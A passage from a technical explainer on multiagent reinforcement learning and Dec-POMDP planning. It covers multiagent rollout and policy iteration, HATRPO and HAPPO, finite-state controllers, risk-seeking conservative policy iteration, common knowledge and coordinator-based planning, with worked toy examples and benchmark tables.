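&\ge q_t(s,\pi_1'(s),\pi_2'(s))\\
&\ge q_t(s,\pi_1'(s),\pi_2(s))\\
&\ge q_t(s,\pi_1(s),\pi_2(s))=v_t^\pi(s).
\end{aligned}$$

The inequality in the second line follows from the assumption about later steps. The one in the third line holds because agent 2 could have kept its old action after agent 1 chose a new one. The last inequality holds because agent 1 could also have kept its old action. The new policy is therefore at least as good as the old one from step $t$, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the first. Each further agent adds one more inequality of the same kind.

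A single round of improvement is called rollout, and the policy the agents start from is the base policy. A team can do rollout while it plays, with each agent simulating its possible actions from the current state and everyone following the base policy afterwards. Policy iteration repeats rollout, using the improved policy as the base policy for the next round.

Even one round of improvement can produce coordination that the base policy lacks. Suppose two flies sit still at positions 0 and 10 on a line, and two spiders start at 6 and 8. Under the base policy, each spider heads for the nearest remaining fly, or the one on the right if there is a tie. Both spiders go right, and the one that started at 8 catches the fly at 10 after two steps. The other spider is then at 8 and has to walk back to 0, so catching both flies takes ten steps.

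With rollout, the spider at 6 compares its two moves. If it goes right, the base policy will need ten steps in total. If it goes left to 5, the base policy will break the tie by sending it right again on the next step, but the total is only eight. The spider therefore goes left. On its next turn it compares six steps with eight and goes left again. The spiders catch both flies in six steps, the fastest possible. In Bertsekas's two-dimensional trials, the spiders learned to encircle a moving fly, and choosing moves in order worked about as well as comparing all joint moves.

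### Where the savings come at a price

Improving one policy at a time can leave the team with a lower payoff, as in the hikers' game. If Alice and Bob start from the equilibrium at the car, they stay there, for a payoff of 1, because one-at-a-time improvement never evaluates the case where both go to the summit. Ordinary policy iteration would compare all four joint actions and send both to the summit, for a payoff of 2.

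The order in which the agents improve their policies can also affect where they end up. If Alice starts at the summit and Bob at the car, they get 0. If Alice chooses first, she joins Bob at the car and they stay there. If Bob chooses first, he joins her at the summit.

*Multiagent Rollout and Policy Iteration for POMDP* (Bhattacharya, Badyal and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to choose the order during play. Every agent works out what it could achieve by going first, and the one with the best result goes first. The remaining agents then repeat the process for the next place. In this example, Bob would go first, because he can raise the payoff to 2 and Alice can raise it only to 1. For ten spiders, the method takes 275 evaluations instead of 50. In the experiments, it improved results modestly but consistently. It can't help hikers who both start at the car, since neither can improve alone.

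Bertsekas acknowledges that rollout can't improve a base policy that is already a Nash equilibrium, but considers this unlikely in practice because base policies usually have to be simple and easy to simulate. This is plausible for spiders that ignore each other. It's less convincing for agents with a shared habit, since a rule like "if we get lost, go back to the car" can be both simple and an equilibrium. His argument also applies only to rollout. Policy iteration repeats the improvement until no agent can do better alone, so it ends at an equilibrium whatever the base policy was. Bertsekas proves that this takes finitely many rounds if agents keep their old action in a tie. *Multiagent Value Iteration Algorithms in Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2020) extends the result to methods that evaluate each policy only approximately before improving it.

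A team could also improve small groups of agents together. For ten spiders, checking every pair takes 45 × 25 = 1,125 evaluations, which is still little computation. But checking pairs can miss improvements that require three agents to switch at once. Bertsekas expects such schemes to depend on the problem and to offer no meaningful guarantee.

Bertsekas (2021), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describes a second form of policy iteration that does reach an optimal joint policy. It treats the choices agents have already made in the current step as part of the state. Bob's policy then includes a response to each of Alice's possible choices, even those she never makes. Suppose his initial policy is to go to the car whatever she does. In the first round, he learns to go to the summit if she does, while she still prefers the car. In the second round, the summit is worth 2 to her because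 he will follow, so she switches.

This brings back the heavy computation that choosing in order was meant to avoid. For ten spiders, each original state becomes about 2.4 million states, one for every possible list of earlier choices. With five actions in each, a full round of improvement takes 12.2 million evaluations per original state, more than the 9.8 million needed to compare all joint moves directly. An approximate version can use a neural network to estimate the values without visiting all these states, but the proof of optimality covers only the exact version.

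### Predicting teammates instead of asking them

Multiagent rollout requires every agent to know the current state and what the agents before it have chosen. The agents must choose in order, but the order can change from step to step. If the state is hidden, they must pool their observations so that they all have the same belief about it. The method therefore doesn't solve the general Dec-POMDP. JESP allows private information during play, but its planning time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

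Agents that wait for earlier agents to choose also can't calculate in parallel. If they calculate at the same time and assume that everyone else will stick to the base policy, they can undo each other's improvements, as Alice and Bob did when both kept changing rooms. Bertsekas suggests that each agent instead use a signalling policy to predict what the earlier agents will choose. For example, a designer can train a neural network beforehand to imitate rollout with communication, so that each agent consults the network instead of waiting for a message.

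Sources disagree about whether the payoff guarantee holds without perfect communication. The abstract of Bertsekas's 2021 article states that precomputed signalling is enough to preserve it, while Bhattacharya and colleagues state that it fails when communication is imperfect. The guarantee holds if every prediction is correct, because the agents then make the same choices as they would with communication. But a trained network will sometimes be wrong, and the proof doesn't cover those cases.

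Bhattacharya and colleagues tested several kinds of prediction on robots that repair damage in a network of 32 locations. The robots shared their belief about the damage, but not always their choices. The table shows the average penalty for damage, so lower is better. Repairs were permanent only in the four-robot version, so the rows aren't comparable with each other.

| Robots | Base policy | Rollout with communication | Others predicted by base policy | Earlier robots predicted by network | Communication only with robots nearby |
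|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,277 | 1,925 | 3,187 | 2,635 | 2,038 |
| 8 | 5,347 | 992 | 2,513 | 1,712 | 1,010 |
| 10 | 4,667 | 799 | 2,487 | 1,533 | 813 |

With four robots, comparing all joint actions gave a cost of 1,879, so choosing in order was nearly as good. With eight or ten robots, comparing all joint actions was impractical. For ten robots, the network preserved 81% of the improvement over the base policy, while assuming the base policy preserved 56%. Communication between robots at most two links apart preserved almost all of the improvement, probably because robots far apart rarely compete for the same repair.

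In a further test, the robots could reach the server that held the shared belief only some of the time. Between contacts, each relied on its own belief. With ten robots and a 40% chance of contact at each step, the cost was lower if the robots kept optimising on their own (1,265) than if they fell back on the base policy (1,399). With an 80% chance, falling back was slightly better, at 921 against 960. A robot that optimises while wrongly assuming that its teammates follow the base policy can leave damage for a teammate to repair when no teammate is coming.

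Hammar and Li (2026), in *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout*, found a case where bad predictions made rollout worse than not using it. They studied an online service that runs on many copies of a program and keeps working as long as fewer than about half are faulty or restarting. Each copy has an agent that decides when to restart it. The base policy restarts a copy once the probability that it is faulty exceeds 90%.

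When an interruption of the whole service carried a high penalty, the base policy had a cost of 413.2 with 70 copies. Running rollout in parallel, with each agent assuming that the others would follow the base policy, raised the cost to 590.6, or 43% more. Too many agents probably restarted at once because each expected most of the others to wait. Agents with a trained signalling network did better than the base policy. When the penalty was low, coordination mattered less, and both methods beat the base policy.

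Hammar and Li also ran the service on real servers. With ten copies, the cost was 209 under the base policy, 173 under rollout with predictions, and 146 under rollout with communication. With 50 copies, the version with communication took too long to run, while the version with predictions, which runs in parallel, remained practical. Their proof of improvement allows for errors in the estimated values, but it covers only the version with communication, and its error bound is looser than the bound for comparing all joint actions.

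### Small steps with neural networks

Rollout chooses an action separately in each state, but changing a neural network to improve its behaviour in one state also affects its behaviour in others. The team's experience also comes from the old policy, so it becomes less informative as the policy changes. Trust-region methods, which researchers first developed for single agents, therefore keep each new policy close to the old one.

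This isn't enough if several agents update at once. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two agents each draw a number from a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the reward is the product of the two numbers. The centres of the curves start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the average reward is −0.0625. The limit on step size lets each agent move its centre by at most 1.

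| | First agent's centre | Second agent's centre | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.0625 |
| Both update at once | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.5625 |
| One after the other | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.9375 |

The first agent moves up because its partner's centre is positive. If the second agent doesn't account for this move, it moves down, because the first agent's old centre was negative. If it does, it moves up too.

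Kuba and colleagues base their general method on a way of splitting up the advantage of a joint action, which is how much better the action is than what the team does on average. For two agents,

$$q(s,a_1,a_2)-v(s)=\bigl[q_1(s,a_1)-v(s)\bigr]+\bigl[q(s,a_1,a_2)-q_1(s,a_1)\bigr],$$

where $q_1(s,a_1)$ is the value of agent 1's action averaged over what agent 2 currently does. Suppose that the hikers each toss a fair coin, for an average payoff of 0.75. If Alice goes to the summit, the average rises to 1, a gain of 0.25. If Bob then goes there too, it rises to 2, a further gain of 1. The gains add up to 1.25, the full advantage of both going to the summit. Value decomposition can't represent this game as a sum of separate scores, but this split always works, because Bob's part may depend on what Alice does.

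In each round, the agents update in a random order. Let $G_i$ be the average advantage that agent $i$ gains from its new policy $\pi_i'$, given the new policies of the agents before it and the old policies of those after it. Kuba and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi')\ \ge\ J(\pi)+\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl[G_i-C\,D(\pi_i,\pi_i')\bigr],$$

where $D$ measures the largest difference between an agent's old and new policies in any state, and $C$ is a constant. The penalty is there because $G_i$ uses the states that the old joint policy visits, and the new one may visit others. Each agent chooses the policy that makes its own bracket as large as possible. It can always get 0 by changing nothing, so the sum can't be negative and the payoff can't fall.

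They also prove that every joint policy the process approaches in the long run is a Nash equilibrium. The result requires every update order to have a fixed chance of being chosen and every agent to give each action at least some small probability. The proof assumes that all agents see the full state.

A guarantee that the payoff never falls doesn't help a team leave a bad equilibrium. If Alice and Bob nearly always go to the car, their expected payoff is close to 1. A hiker gains from favouring the summit only when the other goes to the car less than two-thirds of the time, so to reach the summit by small changes, they would have to pass through joint policies worth at most 2/3. An algorithm that never accepts a lower payoff can't do this. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) uses a different improvement step, which favours actions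 with uncertain but possibly high payoffs.

The exact penalty would also make learning extremely slow. With a discount factor of 0.99, $C$ is 39,600 times the largest advantage, so the agents could take only tiny steps. Kuba and colleagues therefore developed two practical versions. Heterogeneous-agent trust region policy optimisation (HATRPO) limits the average policy change across the states the team visits. Heterogeneous-agent proximal policy optimisation (HAPPO) removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion. Both use estimated advantages, so the exact guarantee doesn't apply to either.

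These versions reuse stored samples instead of collecting new experience after each agent's update. The next agent reweights the samples to match the earlier agents' new policies, as in the first of Sokota's remedies for stale data. Each earlier agent multiplies a sample's weight by another factor, so with many agents a few samples can dominate the estimate. For example, if nine earlier agents had each become 1.2 times as likely to take their actions in a sample, its weight would rise to about 5.2.

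Kuba and colleagues tested HATRPO and HAPPO on simulated robots whose body parts act as separate agents. Both beat three established methods, and HATRPO's lead grew with the number of agents. HATRPO did better than HAPPO on almost every task. On three battles from the computer game StarCraft II, HATRPO, HAPPO and the established method MAPPO all reached a 100% win rate, so those results don't show which is better.

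The robot results don't show how much of the lead came from updating in turn, because two of the three rival methods also gave all agents the same policy network, while HATRPO and HAPPO gave each agent its own. Sharing a network can severely reduce the payoff when agents need to do different things. Kuba and colleagues prove this with a two-action game for an even number of agents, where the payoff is 1 if the first half all choose one action and the second half all choose the other, and 0 otherwise. Agents with separate policies can always get 1, but agents that must all follow the same policy do best when each picks between the actions with equal probability, which gives ten agents an average payoff of about 0.002.

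*Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later showed that HATRPO and HAPPO belong to a broader family of methods in which agents update in random order. This gives HAPPO's clipped objective a theoretical justification that the original proof didn't provide.

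## How does policy iteration work when each agent has little memory?

JESP's planning time grows exponentially because each agent has to track everything its teammate might have observed. An agent has much less to track if its teammate has only five memory states. Limited memory also allows a policy to be written down for a game with no final step, where a table of whole histories would be infinitely long. But the best joint policy may need more memory than the agents have.

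### What is a finite-state controller?

A finite-state controller is a policy with a fixed number of memory states, usually called nodes, and the agent remembers only which node it is in. Each node specifies an action, or a probability for each action. After the agent acts and receives an observation, the controller specifies the next node, or a probability for each possible next node.

In Dec-Tiger, for example, an agent could use five nodes to keep a running count of its hints:

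| Node | Action | Next node after a hint of "left" | Next node after a hint of "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | listen | left ahead by 1 | right ahead by 1 |
| Left ahead by 1 | listen | left ahead by 2 | even |
| Right ahead by 1 | listen | even | right ahead by 2 |
| Left ahead by 2 | open right-hand door | even | even |
| Right ahead by 2 | open left-hand door | even | even |

The count restarts after the agent opens a door, because the game then puts the tiger behind a random door. This controller has five actions and ten transitions and works for any number of steps. A policy that uses the whole history needs 1,023 entries for just ten steps.

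Evaluating a team of controllers is the same kind of calculation as for a single agent. Write $\mathbf q$ for the agents' current nodes. The value of being in state $s$ with these nodes is

$$V(s,\mathbf q)=\sum_{\mathbf a}P(\mathbf a\mid\mathbf q)\Bigl[R(s,\mathbf a)+\gamma\sum_{s',\mathbf o,\mathbf q'}P(s',\mathbf o\mid s,\mathbf a)\,P(\mathbf q'\mid\mathbf q,\mathbf a,\mathbf o)\,V(s',\mathbf q')\Bigr].$$

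This gives one linear equation for each state and combination of nodes. If both agents in Dec-Tiger use the controller above, there are two positions for the tiger and 25 pairs of nodes, so there are only 50 equations to solve.

Controllers also simplify best responses, because an agent can treat its teammate's node as part of the hidden state. In Dec-Tiger, this gives the agent ten combinations of state and node to track at every step. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2026) applies this to games in which only the starting state is uncertain. If the teammates' controllers are deterministic, an agent's observations can only rule out possibilities, and a specialised single-agent planner can exploit that. The agents still improve one at a time and stop at a Nash equilibrium.

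### Why a shared coin helps forgetful agents

A team whose agents remember everything always has a best joint policy without randomness. When memory is limited, the best joint policy may need randomness. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Amato and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with a game that has two states, which the agents can't tell apart. The team earns $R$ if both agents choose A in the first state or both choose B in the second. It loses $R$ for any other pair of choices, and each success moves it to the other state.

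Suppose the agents have no memory. If each tosses its own coin, they make the right joint choice one time in four and lose $R/2$ per step on average. No independent policy without memory does better from both states. Sharing one coin makes them right half the time, so they break even.

A correlation device provides this shared randomness. It is a small random process whose current state all agents can see, and it contains no information about the game. A designer can generate its random numbers in advance and give each agent a copy, so the agents don't need to communicate during play.

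Extra memory can replace the device. If each agent has two nodes and the team starts in the state that rewards A, both can alternate between A and B and earn $R$ at every step. Bernstein and colleagues prove that for any given starting state, some set of larger finite controllers does at least as well without the device. How much larger the controllers must be is an open question.

### Growing and pruning controllers

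Bernstein and colleagues' version of policy iteration starts with any set of controllers, then repeatedly evaluates them, adds nodes, and removes or improves nodes without losing value.

To grow a controller, the planner adds a node for every combination of an action and a choice of existing node to move to after each observation. An agent with $m$ actions, $k$ observations and $N$ nodes gets $mN^k$ new nodes. Starting from one node in Dec-Tiger, three rounds without pruning create 3, 27 and 2,187 nodes per agent, and a fourth would create over 14 million. These match the numbers of deterministic policies for one, two, three and four steps, so growing without pruning is a brute-force search.

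Pruning keeps the search smaller. The planner can remove a node if a random mixture of the agent's other nodes is at least as good in every situation, where a situation includes the state, the teammates' nodes and the shared signal. For example, suppose there are two situations and three nodes:

| Node | Value in situation 1 | Value in situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 10 |
| Z | 4 | 4 |

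Neither X nor Y is better than Z in both situations, but choosing between X and Y by coin toss is worth 5 in each. The planner can delete Z and replace every transition to it with the coin toss. It finds such mixtures by solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

A bounded backup improves a node instead of deleting it. The planner looks for new action and transition probabilities for the node that do at least as well as the old ones in every situation, assuming the agent returns to the old controller after one step. If it finds them, using them at every step does not lower the expected payoff either, by the usual policy-improvement argument.

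These operations preserve enough value for a strong guarantee. After $t$ rounds of growth, the controllers include every deterministic policy for $t$ steps, and pruning never leaves the team worse off than growing alone would. Rewards further in the future matter little because of discounting. If $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step, the algorithm stops when

$$\frac{\gamma^{t+1}R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\le\varepsilon.$$

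The joint policy is then within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum from every starting state. The algorithm can get as close to the optimum as desired in a finite number of rounds, but the controllers can grow without limit. The coordination traps described in earlier sections don't stop the algorithm, because it adds nodes for all agents before discarding any.

In practice, computers run out of memory long before the guarantee becomes useful. In one test problem, two robots try to share a square on a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 for each step together and $\gamma=0.9$. By the formula, getting within 0.1 of the optimum takes 43 rounds, but the computer completed only two before running out of memory. After two rounds, the formula guarantees only that the joint policy is within 7.29 of the optimum. Any policy would satisfy that bound, since even a central controller that sees both robots'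 observations can't get more than 7.13.

| Problem | Start | Growing and pruning | With bounded backups too | Central controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger (3 rounds) | −150 | −98.9 | −20 | 59.8 |
| Meeting on a grid (2 rounds) | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.78 | 7.13 |
| Box Pushing (2 rounds) | −2 | 12.8 | 42.7 | 183.9 |

Pruning reduced the 27 nodes in Dec-Tiger to 15, and the 2,187 nodes to 255. The agents get the payoff of −20 if they listen forever, which loses 2 per step. The central controller has more information than the team, so the best joint policy's payoff may be well below the last column.

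Pruning can leave bad nodes in place because it keeps any node that is useful in at least one situation, even if the teammate acts foolishly in that situation. In Dec-Tiger, the penalty for opening the tiger's door is smaller if both agents open it. A node that opens this door can therefore be the best response to a teammate who is about to open it too, and the teammate's node can survive for the same reason. The planner could safely remove both nodes together, but it checks one agent at a time. Bernstein and colleagues also tried a heuristic version that compares nodes only in a sample of likely situations and prunes all agents' nodes at once. This version loses the guarantee, but it completed more rounds and found better joint policies.

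### Keeping the controllers small

A planner can also fix the number of nodes and use only bounded backups, as in *Bounded Policy Iteration for Decentralized POMDPs* (Bernstein, Hansen and Zilberstein, 2005). No round can then lower the payoff from any starting state, but the process may stop at a local optimum. In the 2009 experiments, the best of 20 such runs beat the full algorithm on all three problems. Adding a shared signal with two states usually helped.

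Larger controllers sometimes did worse, because a change to a node has to be acceptable for every combination of the teammates' nodes, and more nodes mean more combinations that can rule it out. *Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) treats all the probabilities and values as unknowns in one nonlinear program instead of changing one node at a time. The program's exact solution would be the best set of controllers of the chosen size, but it is hard to find, and You and colleagues observe that methods of this kind often end in poor local optima.

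### Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration

Amit Sinha, Matthieu Geist and Aditya Mahajan try to reach better local optima in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (RS-CPI). Each agent has a few memory states. At every step, it uses its current observation $o_i$ and memory state $z_i$ to choose an action $a_i$ and its next memory state $z_i'$. The rule for choosing can differ from step to step, so even an agent with two memory states can base its choices on the time as well as its memory and current observation.

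To improve agent $i$'s rule at step $t$, the planner does four things:

1. It works backwards from the end of the game to compute $Q_t$, the value of each combination of state, observations, memory states and actions, assuming that everyone follows the current joint policy afterwards.
2. It works forwards from the start to compute how likely each combination is at step $t$.
3. It averages $Q_t$ over everything agent $i$ can't see, using the probabilities from the forward pass. The result, $\bar Q_i$, depends only on $o_i$, $z_i$, $a_i$ and $z_i'$.
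4. It shifts the agent's rule towards the action and next memory state with the highest $\bar Q_i$.

The values in the backward pass use information that no agent has during play, but the averaging lets an agent use the final rule on its own.

The planner doesn't use ordinary averages. For an uncertain payoff $X$, it uses the entropic objective

$$\mathcal R_\lambda(X)=\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb E\bigl[e^{\lambda X}\bigr],\qquad \lambda>0,$$

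which gives extra weight to high payoffs. A coin toss for 10 or nothing is worth 5 on average, but 6.20 with $\lambda=0.1$ and 8.63 with $\lambda=0.5$. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the entropic objective approaches the ordinary average, and as $\lambda$ grows, it approaches the best possible payoff.

This is a systematic form of the optimism in hysteretic and lenient learning. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) connects the two through an equivalent way of writing such objectives. For the entropic one, it is

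$$\mathcal R_\lambda(X)=\max_{p'}\Bigl\{\mathbb E_{p'}[X]-\tfrac1\lambda D(p'\,\|\,p)\Bigr\},$$

where $p$ gives the true probabilities and $D$ is the relative entropy, a measure of how far $p'$ departs from them. In effect, the agent may assume better odds than the true ones, at a penalty that grows with the exaggeration.

### A game where optimism helps

Sinha and colleagues illustrate the idea with this common-payoff game:

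| | Partner: action a | Partner: action b |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: action a | 2 | −10 |
| Agent: action b | −10 | 6 |

Suppose both agents start by choosing a with probability 0.9. For the agent that updates first, the expected payoff is $0.9\cdot2-0.1\cdot10=0.8$ for a and −8.4 for b. It settles on a, its partner does the same, and they get 2. The entropic objective can rank b above a instead.

| $\lambda$ | Value of a | Value of b | Agent's choice |
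|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary average) | 0.80 | −8.40 | a |
| 0.5 | 1.79 | 1.40 | a |
| 1 | 1.89 | 3.70 | b |

Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.55, the agent always chooses action b. Its partner therefore chooses b too, and they get a shared payoff of 6.

The expected payoff starts at −0.12, falls to −8.4 when only one agent has switched, and then rises to 6. With $\lambda=1$, the entropic objective rises at both steps, from 2.30 to 3.70 to 6. The agent accepts the first move, despite the lower expected payoff, because it raises the objective currently in use.

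Optimism has an effect only when the partner's choice is uncertain. If the partner is certain to choose a, then b is worth −10 for every $\lambda$. If the partner chooses a with probability $q$, the agent prefers b when $\lambda$ is above roughly $\tfrac14\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is 0.55 for $q=0.9$ and 1.73 for $q=0.999$.

### Why the agents change their policies gradually

Ordinary best responses remove this uncertainty after one round, because they make every rule deterministic. Some situations then never arise, and an agent's choices in them don't affect the payoff, so the planner has no basis for improving them. *Efficiently searching for good agent state based policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Mahajan, 2026) identifies this as the problem even for single agents with one bit of memory.

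RS-CPI therefore uses a mixed update, also called a conservative update. If $\hat\pi_i$ is the rule that always picks the best choice according to $\bar Q_i$, the new rule is

$$\pi_i^{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\pi_i^{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\hat\pi_i.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, an agent switching to b in the example would lower its probability of a from 0.9 to 0.81 instead of to 0. When only one agent's rule at one step changes, moving part of the way can't make the result worse, because the average of $e^{\lambda X}$ under the mixture lies between its averages under the old rule and the better one.

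The planner starts with a positive $\lambda$, lowers it linearly to 0, and then continues with ordinary averages until the joint policy stops improving. The optimism influences which joint policy the agents reach, but the last rounds optimise their actual payoff.

Sinha and colleagues prove that, for any fixed $\lambda$, the entropic objective never falls and the process converges to a local optimum. This guarantee covers the ordinary expected payoff only once $\lambda$ is 0, when the objective and that payoff are the same. The local optimum may be a poor one.

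The local optimum can even be weaker than a Nash equilibrium among policies with the same memory, because the planner changes an agent's rule for only one step at a time. Suppose an agent sees a red or blue light and must press the button of the same colour one step later, when the light is off. Storing the colour doesn't help if the agent always presses red, and using its memory to choose a button doesn't help if it hasn't stored the colour. The planner can therefore leave the agent always pressing red, which is right half the time, although changing both rules together would make it right every time.

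### When betting on the best case misleads

Like hysteretic learning, the entropic objective can mislead agents when rewards are random, because it exaggerates the chance of good luck as well as the chance that a partner will cooperate.

Suppose two agents choose between a safe job and a gamble. If both choose the safe job, they get 3. If both choose the gamble, they get 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 2. If their choices differ, they get 0. With a partner who chooses by tossing a coin, the safe job is worth 1.5 on average and the gamble 1, so ordinary best response leads to the better outcome. With $\lambda=1$, the safe job scores 2.36 and the gamble 7.70, so both agents move towards the gamble.

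Lowering $\lambda$ later may not undo the mistake. Once each agent takes the gamble more than 60% of the time, the gamble also has the higher ordinary average payoff, because an agent that switches alone will usually fail to match its partner. The pair ends up with 2 instead of 3.

### How well does it work on the benchmarks?

Sinha and colleagues tested RS-CPI on four standard problems: Dec-Tiger, Box Pushing, Mars Rovers, and Recycling Robots, the last of which has two robots decide whether to collect cans or recharge. They gave each agent two memory states, ran the planner from five random starting policies, and reported the best result. They also tuned $\alpha$ and the initial $\lambda$ separately for each problem, so a single untuned run could do considerably worse.

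They compared RS-CPI with published results for two planners that let agents use their observation histories. FB-HSVI searches over joint probability distributions of the state and the agents' histories, and PF-MAA* is a heuristic search that may not find the optimal solution. The table shows payoffs over 100 steps, including those for versions of RS-CPI without one or both of its main ingredients.

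| Method | Dec-Tiger | Recycling Robots | Box Pushing | Mars Rovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB-HSVI | 170.90 | 308.78 | not reported | 249.92 |
| PF-MAA* | 170.91 | 308.79 | 2,433.51 | 234.06 |
| RS-CPI | 120.30 | 308.79 | 2,352.18 | 252.63 |
| Mixed updates only | 91.93 | 308.40 | 771.35 | 178.60 |
| Risk-seeking only | −200.00 | 308.40 | 597.68 | 249.29 |
| Neither | −200.00 | 308.40 | 753.44 | 178.40 |

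RS-CPI came close to the best result or slightly exceeded it on three problems, but in Dec-Tiger it got 70% of FB-HSVI's payoff. It did better in some shorter versions of Dec-Tiger, matching FB-HSVI's payoff of 15.57 over nine steps.

Mixed updates and risk-seeking matter most in Box Pushing. The team gets 100 for moving the large box, which requires both agents to push at once, and 10 for each small box, which one agent can move alone. Using both roughly tripled the payoff, but neither was enough by itself. In Dec-Tiger, the versions without mixed updates scored −200, which is what agents get for listening 100 times. In Mars Rovers, risk-seeking alone accounted for almost the whole gain. All versions used the settings tuned for the full method, so separate tuning might have narrowed some of these gaps. In Recycling Robots, every version did about equally well, so the results there are little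 help in comparing them.

The planner's running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, including the number of memory states, and the storage it needs grows in proportion to the number of steps. For Box Pushing with two memory states per agent, $Q_t$ has 640,000 entries at each step. A third agent with the same actions, observations and memory would multiply this by 80, so the method suits small teams. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the rival planners were faster on these benchmarks. Those planners considered only the last three or four observations, which saved time but could fail in problems where older observations matter.

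### Does more memory help?

Sinha and colleagues also varied the number of memory states. With just one, an agent has no memory of the past and reacts only to its current observation and the time. These are the payoffs over 100 steps:

| Memory states per agent | Dec-Tiger | Box Pushing | Mars Rovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −123.01 | 2,228.57 | 252.63 |
| 2 | 120.30 | 2,352.18 | 251.95 |
| 3 | 145.14 | 2,410.70 | 253.93 |
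| 4 | 152.04 | 2,421.33 | not tested |

The paper reports its Mars Rovers results inconsistently. Its main comparison lists 252.63 as the score with two memory states, but its memory comparison lists 252.63 for one memory state and 251.95 for two. Both scores are about 1% higher than FB-HSVI's.

Memory makes a large difference in Dec-Tiger, where one unreliable hint isn't enough to choose a door. With four memory states, the team got 89% of FB-HSVI's payoff. Over 20 steps, three memory states beat FB-HSVI by 31.58 to 28.75, but adding a fourth lowered the score to 30.69. An agent can always ignore extra memory, so this drop must come from the search ending at a worse local optimum.

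In Box Pushing, agents without memory already got 92% of PF-MAA*'s payoff. Both agents start by moving forward, towards each other. When each sees the other in front of it, they turn to face the large box, and when they see the box, they push. Neither has to remember anything, because each agent knows its partner is in position when it sees it. If one agent's first move fails, it turns and pushes a small box instead. In Mars Rovers, too, a rover can see where it is and whether anyone has already done the experiment there.

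Of these benchmarks, Dec-Tiger is the one where limited memory hurts performance most, though it has only two states. Box Pushing and Mars Rovers look far harder when ranked by the number of possible joint policies, as researchers often do. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the field needs benchmarks that require agents to remember more, not just larger ones. Until such benchmarks exist, near-optimal scores with one or two memory states partly reflect the benchmarks themselves, because their observations often contain information the agents would otherwise have to remember.

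## How can agents with different information plan as one?

A planner that chooses for both hikers can send them straight to the summit. This is harder when Alice and Bob have seen different things. If the plan depended on everything that either had seen, neither could follow it alone. Instead, the planner can base the plan on what they both know and give each of them an instruction for each thing they might have seen privately.

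### When is shared information good enough?

Agents can all know the same fact and still be unable to plan as one, as Sokota shows with a story about a game show. The host puts a red hat on Alice and another on Bob. Each can see the other's hat but not their own. The host asks whether they know their own hat is red, and both truthfully say no. Then each decides separately whether to opt in or out. If both opt in and both hats are red, they double their winnings. If both opt out, they keep what they have. Otherwise they lose everything. Both players are cautious and good at logic.

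With nothing else to go on, neither can work out the colour of their own hat, so both opt out.

Suppose that, before asking the question, the host takes Alice aside and tells her that at least one of the hats is red, while Bob secretly watches. The host then tells Bob the same thing while Alice secretly watches. This time, Alice can work out her colour. If her hat weren't red, Bob would have known that his was, and he would have said yes. Bob can reason in the same way, so both know that both hats are red. But Alice doesn't know that Bob was watching when the host spoke to her. As far as she can tell, he may still be unsure of his colour, and they would lose everything if she opted in alone. Bob has the same doubt about her, so both opt out again.

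If the host makes the announcement to both of them together, each can follow the other's reasoning, and both opt in. The announcement gives neither of them new information about the hats, since each could already see a red one. It only changes what they know about each other's knowledge.

Let $K_1$ be the facts that everyone in a group knows, and let $K_{n+1}$ be the facts in $K_n$ that everyone knows to be in $K_n$. A fact is common knowledge if it belongs to all of these sets. After the secret conversations, the fact that both hats are red is in $K_1$ but not in $K_2$. No finite level would be enough for Alice and Bob to coordinate. If they had agreed to opt in whenever the fact was in $K_5$, each would have to know that it was in $K_5$, which would put it in $K_6$. An agreement about $K_6$ would in turn require the fact to be in $K_7$, and so on.

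Common knowledge can take a lot of computation to work out because it includes everything the group can deduce together. Public knowledge includes only what all agents have openly observed. If Alice shows Bob her driving licence, it is public knowledge that she has one. It is also common knowledge that she passed a driving test, but this isn't public knowledge because they have to deduce it. A program can keep track of public knowledge just by recording each public observation.

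### A coordinator that gives instructions

If every observation is public, an imaginary coordinator can choose a joint action at each step. This works even if the state is hidden, because all the agents have the same belief about it.

Private observations make planning difficult because the coordinator can't base Bob's action on something only Alice saw, but ignoring these observations would waste information. The coordinator could choose the whole joint policy before the game starts, but it would then have to search through every joint policy.

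*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) describes a coordinator that sees only public observations. At each step, it gives every agent a prescription, which lists an action for each thing the agent might have observed privately. The agent then takes the action listed for what it did observe. Control theorists had already used the idea for particular patterns of sharing, such as delayed or periodic sharing, as the tutorial *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) recounts.

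Nayyar and colleagues start with a one-step game. Two agents both see a public signal, which is 0 or 1. Each also sees its own private signal, again 0 or 1, and chooses between two actions. An agent's policy must specify an action for each of the four signal combinations, so each agent has 16 policies and there are 256 joint policies. The coordinator waits for the public signal, then chooses a prescription for each agent, which specifies an action for each of the agent's two possible private signals. Each agent has four possible prescriptions, so the coordinator compares 4 × 4 = 16 pairs for each public signal. That makes 32 evaluations in total instead of 256.

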